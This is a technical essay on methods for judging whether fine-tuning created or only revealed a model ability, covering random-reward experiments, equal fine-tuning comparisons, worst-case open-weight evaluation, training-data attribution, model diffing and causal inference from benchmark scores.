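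By late 2026, researchers had shown that reinforcement learning often makes existing abilities reliable and sometimes adds new ones. A developer can't settle its own case by citing either result. Most of these experiments used small open models (1 to 32 billion parameters) and provide little evidence about the much longer training of the largest models. The developer has to sample its own earlier checkpoint on the same tasks, with the same tools and number of attempts.

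### Random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (2025) trained a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were right. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 points with random rewards and by 29.1 points with rewards for correct answers, according to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026). Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the 21.4-point gain must have come from something already in the model or from the mechanics of the training.

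This is placebo training applied to rewards, and it shows that most of the usual gain did not require correct feedback. Correct feedback alone may still contribute more than the remaining 7.7 points, because either kind of reward might be enough to bring out the same ability, and their effects would then overlap.

What the model had beforehand is less clear. The original explanation was that it had a useful habit of reasoning in the style of computer code. The training algorithm uses clipping, which limits how much each update can change an answer's probability and may favour answers that are already likely. If so, random rewards would strengthen the habit.

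Others replied that the test problems had leaked into the model's training data. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of each problem, while Llama3.1-8B, a model from another company, could reconstruct 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports a test on newly generated calculations that the model can't have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved performance on these calculations, random rewards brought at most small and unstable gains, and rewards for wrong answers made performance collapse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports a search for the layers inside the model that trigger memorised answers.

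Leakage may not explain all the gains from random rewards. Some researchers saw such gains in models outside the Qwen family and attribute them to the strength of the starting model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) discusses other work that found no consistent gain from random rewards, and sometimes a loss. The experiments differ in their prompts, models and clipping, and *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open.

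The starting model matters on any of these accounts, so random rewards may be useful as a diagnostic tool. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that two versions of a model changed by different amounts after training on the same answers with the same random rewards. Even strings of random tokens had very different effects depending on whether they were accompanied by an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The instruction specified the kind of task but contained no solution.

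A developer could train a copy of its own model with random rewards in the same way. If the copy improves as much as the real model on vulnerability tasks, the content of the rewards did not cause the gain. The developer would then need to test the copy on flaws that nobody had disclosed when the developer collected its training data, to find out whether the training brought out a skill or remembered answers.

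### The same practice for every model

A developer may be unable to find a prompt that brings out an ability, or may not know how much relevant training each model has already had. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, deal with this by giving every model the same extra training before comparing them. They use "training on the test task" to mean preparing a model for the kind of question in a test, for example by including multiple-choice exercises in pre-training. Unlike leakage, this doesn't require training on any of the actual questions.

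They wanted to know why newer models scored higher than older ones that had used the same amount of computation in pre-training. Their method has four steps:

1. They tested 56 base models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.
2. They fitted a curve relating each model's score to its pre-training computation, with an added term for models trained after November 2023. This term is the gap between newer and older models at equal computation, and it came to 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.
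3. They fine-tuned every model on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K.
4. They tested all the models again and refitted the curve. The gap was now about half a point on both tests and no longer significant.

The older models improved much more than the newer ones, as one would expect if the newer ones had already been trained this way.

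Two further checks support the method. First, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned some copies of the older models on the same kind of data. This created gaps of 8.6 and 22.3 points, similar to the real ones. After all the models were fine-tuned further, both gaps fell to 0.6. Second, they rewrote two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, as multiple choice. Newer models had shown no advantage in the original format, where a model chose the most likely continuation of a text, but they led by more than 11 points when the same questions were multiple choice. They led because they were better at multiple choice, not because they had learned more of the content, and leaked answers are an unlikely explanation.

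| Test | Gap before equal fine-tuning | Size of the gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |
| ARC, as multiple choice | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |
| MMLU Pro | 3.6 points | 2.4 points |
| MATH, hardest level | 1.6 points | 1.3 points |

If the newer models had known much more than older models with the same pre-training computation, they should have stayed ahead on MMLU after equal fine-tuning. The gap vanished, which rules out a large advantage that survives such fine-tuning. Models with more pre-training computation still scored higher, so the fine-tuning did not simply make all models alike.

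The precision of the results limits how small an advantage they can rule out. In a separate causal analysis, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimate the advantage that does not come from practice at −0.4 points on MMLU, with a standard error of 0.9, and at 0.0 on GSM8K, with a standard error of 3.2. The one-sided upper bounds are about 1 point on MMLU and 5 points on GSM8K. The GSM8K result is therefore compatible with a real advantage of 5 points out of the original 19.

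Closing the gap by fine-tuning also doesn't prove that the older models had the ability all along. Training on 600,000 mathematics problems may teach mathematics as well as bring out existing ability. If so, the newer models really were better at mathematics before the fine-tuning, and the older ones caught up by learning. The result shows that a modest amount of task-specific training is enough to produce the newer models' advantage. This is a weaker claim than that the ability was already there, but still useful to a developer who wants to know what someone could easily do with an older model.

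The causal reading also assumes that practice reaches a saturation point, beyond which earlier practice makes no difference. Otherwise, models that started with more practice would stay ahead even after equal fine-tuning, so a remaining gap may reflect earlier practice rather than a difference in capability. On MMLU Pro, where questions have ten options, the newer models kept a significant lead. But the fine-tuning questions mostly had four options, and when the researchers cut MMLU Pro to four, the lead fell to 1.6 points and was no longer significant.

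In the running example, the developer would use the same vulnerability tasks to fine-tune both the comparison model and the model trained on code reviews. If both then score 60%, the code reviews gave no advantage that remained after this fine-tuning. To say that the ability was there before any of this training, the developer would still need the comparison model's results without this fine-tuning, using good prompts and many attempts.

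### What later training could bring out

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can fine-tune it, so the developer needs to know which abilities they could bring out or add. To find out, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger of its gpt-oss models to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity before releasing them in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this test, which used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods and assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

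The fine-tuned model improved substantially in biology, mostly because it stopped refusing requests and could search the web, but it hardly improved in cybersecurity. Overall, it remained below OpenAI's o3, which was also below the level that the company classes as High risk. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach that level either, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

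Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the other companies' open models they compared it with. This makes gpt-oss look more capable relative to the others than it would if they had fine-tuned them all. The bias works against OpenAI's conclusion that the release added little to what was already available, which makes that conclusion safer. If OpenAI had fine-tuned only the competitors' models, the comparison would have been very weak evidence for the same conclusion.

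The study's "worst case" is the worst that OpenAI managed to produce. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited, that their scaffolds were simple, and that someone might gain more by restoring material that OpenAI had filtered out of pre-training. Their scores are therefore a lower limit on what later training could achieve. Treating them as an upper limit assumes that nobody else will do much better. That was reasonable for most attackers in 2025, but it becomes less so as methods improve, and a developer can't recall published weights.

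Wallace and colleagues also warn against looking only at what each release adds to existing models, because several releases could each add a little and together reach a dangerous level. A developer that argues an earlier model already had an ability faces the same problem, because showing this doesn't make the ability acceptable.

### Whether revealing an ability adds to the risk

Even if fine-tuning only revealed an ability, users may have had no practical way to use it before. In that case, a critic can fairly object that the developer still caused a risk.

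How much the fine-tuning matters depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. Suppose it raises an attack's success rate from 1% to 50% per attempt. Against a live system that locks out intruders after three attempts, the chance of success rises from 3% to 88%. For an attacker who can make 256 attempts on a private copy of the software, it rises from 92% to nearly 100%. Li and Liu would call the change elicitation for the attacker with 256 attempts, but might well call it creation for the attacker with three. Wallace and colleagues make a similar distinction. They estimated that their model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. That many attempts might be feasible for someone searching open-source code, but would probably deter anyone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

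It also matters whether outsiders could already get the ability from the earlier model. If that model's weights are public and a better prompt is enough to bring out the ability, outsiders could have found it without the developer, and the fine-tuning adds little. If the developer never released the earlier model, or only the developer could afford the training, users get the ability through the release of the fine-tuned version.

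The claim that the capability was already there can still be true and useful despite this objection. If it is true, the developer should look for other prompts or training that would bring out the same skill in the earlier model. But the claim is no reason to treat the fine-tuning as harmless. The developer should report the success rate per attempt before and after the fine-tuning, and the number of attempts a realistic attacker could make.

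## Evidence from the model's weights and activations

Sampling an earlier checkpoint can show that the model could already find certain flaws, but not where the skill came from. Researchers can look for the source inside a model in three ways, all more useful for finding a cause than for ruling one out. They can estimate which training examples an ability depends on, compare the model's internal activity before and after the intervention, or transfer part of the change between those two versions and test whether the ability moves with it.

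### Tracing an ability to training examples

Training-data attribution gives each training example a score for how much it contributed to something the model does. The best-known method uses influence functions. It needs the trained weights θ, the training examples, and a measurement f of the model's behaviour, such as the probability it assigns to a correct description of a flaw. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, give the influence of an example z as

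I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

L(z, θ) is the model's loss on the training example z, which is lower when the model predicts z better. The gradients ∇f and ∇L describe how the measurement f and the loss respond to small changes in each weight. The Hessian, H, is a matrix describing how the average training loss curves around the trained weights. The output is a ranking of the training examples by score. A positive score means that giving z slightly more weight in training would raise f.

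Suppose a model has a single weight, and training brings it as close as possible to the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, with half the squared distance as the loss. The trained weight is their mean, 4. If f is the weight itself, the influence of each number is the number minus the mean, so 10 has an influence of 6. Each number accounts for one of the five terms in the loss, so the predicted fall in the weight from removing 10 is 6/5 = 1.2. The actual fall is 1.5, to 2.5. The error is larger if both 4 and 10 are removed, because the predicted fall is still 1.2 (4 has an influence of 0) but the weight falls by 2.

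The formula is inexact here because it describes a tiny change in an example's weight in training, after which training settles into a nearby solution. A developer usually wants to know what would happen if it removed the examples entirely and retrained. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, calculated both quantities exactly for a simple image classifier and found that they could rank the examples differently. The ranking also depended on the choice of f. This is a problem for hacking skill because f must vary smoothly with the model's weights, and whether an exploit works does not. The developer has to use a stand-in, such as the probability of a written solution.

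The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which is usually not the case for neural networks, as Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in *Under the Influence*. In large models, the Hessian is also far too large to calculate, so researchers approximate it. Even the gradient of one training example takes up 16 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters, according to Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*.

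### How well the estimates match retraining

The usual way to test a data attribution method is to remove many random sets of training examples, retrain the model each time, and correlate the predicted results with the real ones. A correlation of 1 means that the method put the results in the right order. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), which traces each example's effect through every step of training, reached 0.97 for a 2-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on instructions when 1% of the data was removed. Two widely used approximations, TRAK and EK-FAC, did no better than guessing in the same experiment, and their estimates were of the wrong order of magnitude. A developer that wants to deny an effect needs an upper limit on its size, which a ranking doesn't provide.

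MAGIC keeps the starting weights and the order of the data fixed, so its estimates apply to one particular model. It could suit a developer that wants to know why this release can find these flaws. But its accuracy declined as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data, and they removed at most 20%. Code reviews may make up an entire fine-tuning stage, so removing them all could exceed the range they tested.

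One MAGIC measurement also takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* that one pass can handle any weighted combination of tasks, so the measurement can be an average over all the vulnerability tasks. But a developer with a single suspect set of data could use less compute by retraining without it. MAGIC is worth the compute when the developer wants predictions for many sets, since one pass covers them all.

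There is little evidence for the methods that need less compute. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports a best correlation of 0.11 on a model with 14 million parameters, after a wide search for good settings. Heo and colleagues tested their method on models with up to 32 billion parameters, but checked it against retraining only on the much smaller GPT-2. For the larger models, they compared it with another influence estimate. Checking against retraining takes a lot of compute even for small models. *LoRIF* (2026) needed 2,550 training runs to measure the effects of removing each of 50 examples individually from GPT-2's training data, because the effect of one example is easily lost in the variation between runs.

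Luo and colleagues tested influence scores on four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They looked for the fine-tuning examples that most encouraged or discouraged a model from admitting that a question has no known answer. They then deleted the top- or bottom-ranked 2.5% of the data, or doubled its weight, and retrained. The results were inconsistent and sometimes the opposite of what was predicted.

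An insensitive test can't explain this failure, because rewriting the answers in the same examples had large effects. Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests. One model scored 0.84 on a safety test before any change, and 0.83 whether they deleted the examples that supposedly helped or those that supposedly hurt. When they rewrote the supposedly helpful examples to teach the opposite behaviour, the score fell to 0.42, compared with 0.63 for rewriting random examples. The ranking had therefore found examples where new content would matter, but this doesn't show that their original content had mattered.

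In July 2026, Rosser and Lee reported a similar failure in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on about 25,000 examples and chose seven habits that seemed to result from this training, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. They then used several attribution methods to rank the examples by their estimated contribution to each habit. Removing the top 10% or 25% and retraining mostly reduced the habit no more than removing the same number at random. The main exception was refusing harmful requests. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained both "valid" and a word like "feeling", yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" less often.

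Such a result does not prove that a developer's fine-tuning was harmless. Most of the habits also appeared when Rosser and Lee trained the model on coding problems alone. The habits required some fine-tuning, but almost any seems to have brought them out, so no particular group of examples was necessary. Rosser and Lee suspect that the habits were already in the checkpoint as part of an assistant-like character, but they allow that the training may have taught the model these habits through faint cues spread over all the data.

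Rosser and Lee found that removing bold formatting from the training answers did not stop the model from using bold. This result is in doubt because a commenter on their post ran a quick replication in which removing the formatting from the right examples did reduce the model's use of bold.

### Comparing the model before and after

Researchers use model diffing to look for differences in what two models compute. They run both models on the same text and record their activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. A crosscoder is a separate, smaller network that learns to rebuild both sets of activations from a shared list of features. Each feature is a pattern in the activations that ideally represents one recognisable thing, such as code that copies data without checking its length. A feature that is strong in the fine-tuned model and absent from the comparison model may be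 something the fine-tuning added.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes the procedure for pairs of models from different companies:

1. The researchers collected 100 million matching pairs of activations from the middle layers of the two models. Half the text came from web pages and half from chat conversations.
2. They trained the crosscoder to rebuild these activations, with about 200 features active at a time.
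3. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature after reading the passages that activated it most.
4. For features that might explain a difference in behaviour, they artificially strengthened or weakened the feature in a running model and checked whether its behaviour changed.

The last step matters because a feature can differ between two models without affecting how either behaves. The first step limits what a crosscoder can find. Web pages and chats contain few working exploits, so a developer studying hacking would have to add suitable code.

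An ordinary crosscoder can miss the effects of narrow fine-tuning. If training on code reviews changes only a small part of the activations, the crosscoder can rebuild nearly everything while ignoring that part. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives extra weight to whatever differs between the original and fine-tuned models on the same text. The method was tested on 10 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, each fine-tuned to have a known peculiarity such as belief in a false fact. It reliably found features that caused the planted behaviours. It did better than other methods built on learned features, but only as well as methods that don't use them.

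Even a complete list of new features could miss the effect of an intervention. A model may already have a feature for unchecked copying but not act on it. If the code reviews teach the model to report the copying it already detects, its score will rise without any new feature. The developer then has to test whether the changed connection between the feature and the model's output raised the score, which requires intervening on the model's internal computation.

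### Moving a change from one model into the other

Activation patching copies activations from one running model into another. The researcher runs the fine-tuned model on a task and saves its activations at one layer. The comparison model then runs on the same text, with its own activations at that layer replaced by the saved ones. Repeating this for each layer shows where the difference between the models arises. The usual output is the share of the difference that moves with the activations. If the comparison model scores 45%, the fine-tuned one 52% and the patched one 50%, the share is

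(50 − 45)/(52 − 45) ≈ 71%

Patching works best when both models descend from the same checkpoint, because otherwise the same values may represent different things in each. The location of the patch also matters. Patching the whole final layer moves the entire difference between the models, but only because that layer determines the output. For a disputed effect, the share of the difference that patching moves can be unreliable. If the true difference is a point or less, the denominator is close to zero and chance can produce almost any share.

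A weight transplant instead moves the change that fine-tuning made to the weights. The developer subtracts the weights before fine-tuning from the weights afterwards and adds the difference to another model of the same design. Subtracting the difference from the fine-tuned model undoes the training. If fine-tuning was the last step, this restores the previous checkpoint, so the developer could learn just as much by testing that checkpoint.

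Subtraction is more useful when other training followed. If the developer went on to reward the model for completing programming tasks, subtracting the weight change from the code-review training gives a rough idea of what the model would be like without the reviews, and takes almost no compute. A rerun without the reviews could give a different result, because the later training started from a model that had seen them and might otherwise have changed the weights differently. If the model's first few successes came from the reviews and the later training built on those successes, some of the reviews' effect will remain after the subtraction.

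### Wrappers over old abilities

In an early experiment on undoing fine-tuning, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) trained small models to count letters in strings (*Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*). In one set-up, a model learned to count the letter *a* and saw very little counting of *b*. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count *b* on strings that always contained one more *b* than *a*, so the model could get the right answer by counting *a* and adding one.

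After fine-tuning, the model seemed to have lost the ability to count *a*. But when Jain and colleagues removed 5 to 15 of its neurons, it counted *a* well again and became worse at counting *b*. They called the removed part a "wrapper", a small transformation on top of an old ability. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, could also still predict the number of *a*s. These results were clearest when fine-tuning changed the weights in small steps. Larger steps altered the underlying ability more.

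A little further training also restored old abilities. Jain and colleagues took models that wrote children's stories, fine-tuned them to leave out plot twists, then trained them to include twists again. After 30 steps, between 44% and 88% of the stories had a twist, depending on the version, compared with 31% for a model that had never seen twists. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each was calculated from about 16 stories, so the smaller differences mean little.

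The wrapper finding gives only limited support to a developer that denies having caused a gain. It shows that an apparently new ability can be a small addition to an old one. But the model became worse at counting *b* without the wrapper, so the fine-tuning had caused its performance on that task. The old ability that survived fine-tuning was counting *a*.

Later work on larger models shows that a model gains an ability more slowly from fine-tuning if it never had that ability before. O'Brien and colleagues filtered biology documents out of the pre-training data for some models, then fine-tuned those models on 300 million tokens of papers about dangerous biology. The models improved but still scored noticeably worse than the model trained on unfiltered data.

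Rosser and Lee found both patterns in one model. They cut off answers just before a habit would have appeared and had the earlier checkpoint continue them. For most habits, the checkpoint continued much as the fine-tuned model did. The exceptions were refusing harmful requests and validating feelings, which seem to have come from the fine-tuning. However, these are all habits of style and conduct, and skill at finding vulnerabilities may not follow the same patterns. The models are also far smaller than the leading ones of 2026.

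### What an exclusion would require

To use a model's weights and activations to rule out fine-tuning as the cause of an ability, a developer must show that undoing the internal changes from fine-tuning leaves the ability intact, and that transplanting those changes into a model without the ability does not create it.

| After undoing the changes | After transplanting them | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
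| The ability remains | It does not appear | The fine-tuning did not cause the ability |
| The ability remains | It appears | The fine-tuning can produce the ability, but so can something else in the model |
| The ability disappears | It appears | The fine-tuning caused the ability |
| The ability disappears | It does not appear | The fine-tuning works only in combination, or the procedure damaged the model |

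The developer should apply its equivalence margin to both experiments. It also needs to check the model's other abilities, since a damaged model will lose its hacking skill along with everything else. Transplanting a random change of the same size shows roughly how much harm the procedure itself does.

The developer needs to transplant the change into a model that lacks the ability, such as the checkpoint behind the old release. If the developer is right, the later checkpoint could already find the flaws without the fine-tuning, so a transplant into it can't create the ability. But a change learned on one checkpoint may not work on another, so the transplant could fail even if the fine-tuning had caused the gain. Moving a change with a known effect between the same two checkpoints would show whether transplants between them can work.

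### Why finding no mechanism is weak evidence

If a developer searches the fine-tuned model and finds no changes related to vulnerabilities, that is some evidence that the fine-tuning did not cause the gain. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the search would find a mechanism if there were one. Suppose a tool finds 30% of real mechanisms and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is none. Finding nothing is then 95/70, or about 1.4, times as likely if there is no mechanism as if there is one. If the tool found 90% of real mechanisms with the same false alarm rate, the ratio would be 9.5.

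Current tools analyze only part of what a model computes. A crosscoder trained on one layer can miss a change elsewhere, and it can't show anything that its features fail to reconstruct. Heo and colleagues explain that the approximation behind EK-FAC ignores interactions between layers. Skill at finding vulnerabilities may also depend on many small changes that only matter together over thousands of words of reasoning, but most of these methods analyze short passages or single answers.

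When a researcher removes one part of a model, other parts can also compensate for it, which is known as self-repair. Suppose the fine-tuning creates two components, either of which can recognise an unchecked copy. The second normally does nothing because the first has already recognised the copy. When the researcher removes the first, the second takes over and the score stays at 52%. As with redundant training data, the researcher has to remove both together to see the effect. This is harder with components than with training data, because nobody has a complete list of a model's components.

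### Planting a known effect

Planting an effect and looking for it is the most direct way to learn what a tool would miss. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts that it could not have learned elsewhere. They tested whether attribution methods ranked the documents that stated a fact above all others. TRAK found about 90% of these documents when there was one per fact, but less than 10% when there were 50. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45% over the same range. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the test questions brought TRAK close to zero. A keyword search did well throughout, helped by the distinctive names in the facts.

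This is a problem for a developer that wants to rule out a large set of code reviews as the cause, because thousands of them may teach the same lesson. But the test also helped Yu and colleagues improve the methods. The relevant evidence was in a few words of each document, and averaging over the whole document obscured it. Giving those words more weight raised the share of documents each method found by 35 to 72 percentage points. The improvement partly carried over to a separate set of facts. Removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retraining the model lowered accuracy by 8% with the original calculation and by 40% with the new one.

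Sindlinger and colleagues used attribution methods to look for a known cause in pre-training data. They trained small models with and without sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern, and kept the test items that only the model trained with those sentences got right. In the model with the most training data, up to 86% of the ten most influential sentences contained the pattern for phrases like "there are few cars", depending on the method. For reflexive pronouns, as in "the boy hurt himself", the figure for that model was at most 30%, though it was higher for models trained on less data. Many of the other influential sentences were still relevant, like "the boy hurt his knee". So a developer that finds no code reviews among the most influential examples can't conclude that code reviews contributed nothing.

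Rosser and Lee also planted an effect before relying on their methods. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on the mixture made the model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Each method then chose 6,000 examples to remove before retraining:

| How they chose the examples | Share of the risky examples removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
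|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| At random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Comparison of activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| A language model reading each example | 97% | 0% |

EK-FAC, which took the most compute of the methods tested, barely did better than chance. The comparison of activations removed slightly fewer risky examples but lowered the rate of harmful answers much more, so either some risky examples matter more than others or the results vary a lot between training runs. Having a language model read the data worked best.

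The same language-model method mostly failed on the habits of OLMo 3. It had found a planted cause that made up half the data, but that gave little reason to expect it to find one spread thinly over 25,000 examples. To test a tool for its own case, a developer could invent a type of software flaw, write reviews that teach the model to recognise it, mix them into the real code reviews in varying numbers, and train a copy of the model on each mixture. If the tool misses the planted reviews when they raise the score by 5 points, its failure to find anything in the real reviews can't rule out a 5-point effect.

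## Comparing existing models when the run cannot be repeated

Sometimes nobody can rerun the training. The developer may have deleted the old checkpoint or may be unable to afford another run, and outsiders often have only the published scores. Researchers then have to compare existing models. Any estimate from this comparison depends on an assumption about how the model would have scored without the intervention, and collecting more scores doesn't make that assumption true.

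### Models that differ in everything at once

Two models released a year apart usually differ in their data, methods and amount of computation, so it is very hard to tell from their scores how much each difference contributed. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, collects estimates of how much improvements in methods reduce the computation needed to reach the same ability. The estimates range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

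Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated two of these contributions, training data and model recipes, by building new models. They took a published recipe and a public collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025, then trained small models on combinations from different years. Better data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. But these models used a tiny fraction of the computation that leading models use, and the ten tests were fairly easy, so the split may be different for leading models.

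### Adjusting for a common cause

An analyst who can't run such an experiment can still compare like with like. The back-door condition, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl formulated, tells the analyst which variables to hold constant. It has two parts:

- None of these variables is an effect of the intervention.
- Together they block every path between the intervention and the outcome that starts with an arrow pointing into the intervention.

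Such a path is called a "back door" because it links the intervention to the outcome through something that came before the intervention. If the condition holds, the analyst can compare models with and without the intervention within each group, then average the differences, weighting each group by its share of all the models.

Suppose there are 100 models, half on an old base model and half on a new one, and that developers fine-tuned the new base much more often:

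| Base model | Fine-tuned models | Average score | Other models | Average score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 10 | 41% | 40 | 40% | 1 point |
| New | 40 | 52% | 10 | 51% | 1 point |
| All | 50 | 49.8% | 50 | 42.2% | 7.6 points |

The raw comparison suggests that fine-tuning adds 7.6 points. After adjustment for the base model, it adds 1.

Adjustment fails if the analyst hasn't measured an important common cause. It is also impossible if the groups don't overlap. If developers had fine-tuned all 50 models built on the new base, nobody could tell from those models how the base scores without fine-tuning. The running example has this problem because the old release had none of the three changes and the new one has all of them.

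*Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) applied the back-door formula to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of scores for 4,576 models on six benchmarks, adjusting for pre-training compute. Fine-tuning appeared to raise scores by 13.9 points on following instructions and 3.7 on hard mathematics, and to lower them by 4.4 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, and 0.9 on a set of reasoning tasks.

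Jin and colleagues warn against reading their estimates as causal effects, so that last figure does not establish that fine-tuning fails to improve reasoning. The estimates would be causal only if people applied the same mix of fine-tuning to every base model, an assumption Jin and colleagues consider hard to defend. If people tend to pick Qwen models for mathematics because those models respond well to it, the adjusted estimates will be biased. Adjusting for computation also leaves out differences in data, which can be large even between base models trained with equal computation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models had often been trained on the kinds of question used in tests.

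The estimates also depend on the method. When Jin and colleagues instead fitted a curve relating scores to computation, the estimated effect on mathematics fell from 3.7 points to 0.7. "Fine-tuning" here covers thousands of different procedures, some of which left a model worse than its base, so an average near zero is weak evidence of what one particular set of code reviews did.

### Causal links between abilities

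Jin and colleagues' main aim was to find out which abilities cause others. This matters for denials because training that targets one ability could raise another indirectly. Their method has three steps:

1. They grouped the models by base model, so that differences within a group come mostly from later training.
2. Within each group, they looked for independent sources of variation in the six scores.
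3. They searched for three hidden abilities that relate to the benchmarks in the same way in every group, while allowing the strength of the links between the abilities to differ.

They concluded that general reasoning influences instruction-following, which in turn influences mathematics. If so, a developer that trained a model only to follow instructions couldn't assume that the training had not changed the model's mathematical ability.

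The method can't show that an ability is definitely not a cause, because it assumes from the start that every pair of abilities has a causal link. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is restrictive. For instance, two abilities might rise together only because people tend to train both.

The results also change with the choice of models. Jin and colleagues' main analysis covers the four base models that fitted the theory best after they left out a fifth. When they added two others, the first ability no longer looked like general reasoning but like a trade-off between general and specialised skills. When they removed models that had become worse than their base, the theory fitted less well. For one of the Qwen models, the estimated influence of reasoning on instruction-following fell from 1.70 to −0.18. The link from instruction-following to mathematics changed less.

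They tested that link by experiment, fine-tuning four base models on IFEval, the benchmark for following instructions:

| Base model | Instruction-following, before and after | Hard mathematics, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12% → 50% | 5% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% → 50% | 23% → 28% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% → 55% | 29% → 32% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16% → 63% | 13% → 12% |

Jin and colleagues treat this as support for the link, but mathematics improved in only two of the four models. The other two don't refute the link either. The models were trained and tested on the same instruction-following questions, so part of the large rise in their instruction-following scores may come from memorization. Llama's unchanged mathematics score would be much better evidence against the link if its ability to follow new instructions had clearly improved.

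### Comparing two rises

A developer whose releases don't overlap may still have a sister line of models that received the later checkpoint and the new scaffold at the same time, but not the code reviews. Difference-in-differences compares how much each line rose:

| | Old release | New release | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned line | 40% | 52% | 12 points |
| Sister line | 41% | 51% | 10 points |

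The sister line's rise estimates what the other two changes did. Without the code reviews, the fine-tuned line would have gone from 40% to about 50%, and this 50% is the stand-in for Y(0). The estimated effect of the fine-tuning is

(52 − 40) − (51 − 41) = 2 points

The sister line started one point higher, but this doesn't matter because the method compares only the rises.

The estimate relies on parallel trends, the assumption that both lines would have risen by the same amount without the fine-tuning. The assumption fails if the developer chose which line to fine-tune based on its performance. Suppose the developer fine-tuned a line on the code reviews because it was falling behind, and it would otherwise have gained only 5 points. In that case, the fine-tuning added 7 points.

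The comparison also fails if the fine-tuning affected the sister line. If the fine-tuned models wrote some of the sister line's training examples, part of that line's 10-point rise came from the code reviews. Subtracting the full rise then hides some of the fine-tuning's effect, so a developer that wants to deny an effect should check for this above all.

Trends that are parallel on one scale may not be parallel on another. If the sister line had gone from 80% to 90%, the estimated effect of fine-tuning would still be 2 points. But the sister line's odds of success would have risen from 4 to 9, or 2.25-fold, while the fine-tuned line's odds rose only about 1.6-fold. Fine-tuning would then seem to help when measured in points but do harm when measured in odds, and we couldn't tell from the four scores which scale is right. The problem is small when the two lines start close together, as they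 do here at 40% and 41%.

The usual check is whether the two lines' scores rose in parallel before the intervention. Suppose that in four earlier rounds of releases, the first line's rise differed from the sister line's by +3, −4, +1 and −2 points. An estimate of 2 is compatible with no effect, and also with a 5-point effect that ordinary drift has reduced by 3. Asking more questions makes each score more precise but does not reduce the drift. The developer still needs more questions than before, because the estimate combines the errors of four scores. With 200 separate questions per model, the estimate's standard error is about 7 points.

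The design is stronger when it compares thousands of items and chance decides which ones receive the treatment. In 2024, Pietro Lesci and colleagues used it to study memorisation, which they defined as the effect that training on a text has on a model's ability to predict that text. They used Pythia, a family of open models with public checkpoints and a known order of training data. At each stage, they compared texts the model had already trained on with texts it had not. Both kinds become easier to predict as a model improves, so only the extra improvement on the first kind counts as memorisation. Parallel trends are plausible here because the order of the texts was random. The researchers found that larger models memorise more strongly and for longer, and that small models can be used to predict memorisation in larger ones.

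In 2025, the same group used another design from economics to study tokenisers, the programs that split text into pieces for a model. A tokeniser ranks candidate pieces and keeps those above a cut-off, so pieces just above and just below it are otherwise much alike. In a small model, keeping a piece made its characters up to 17 times as probable.

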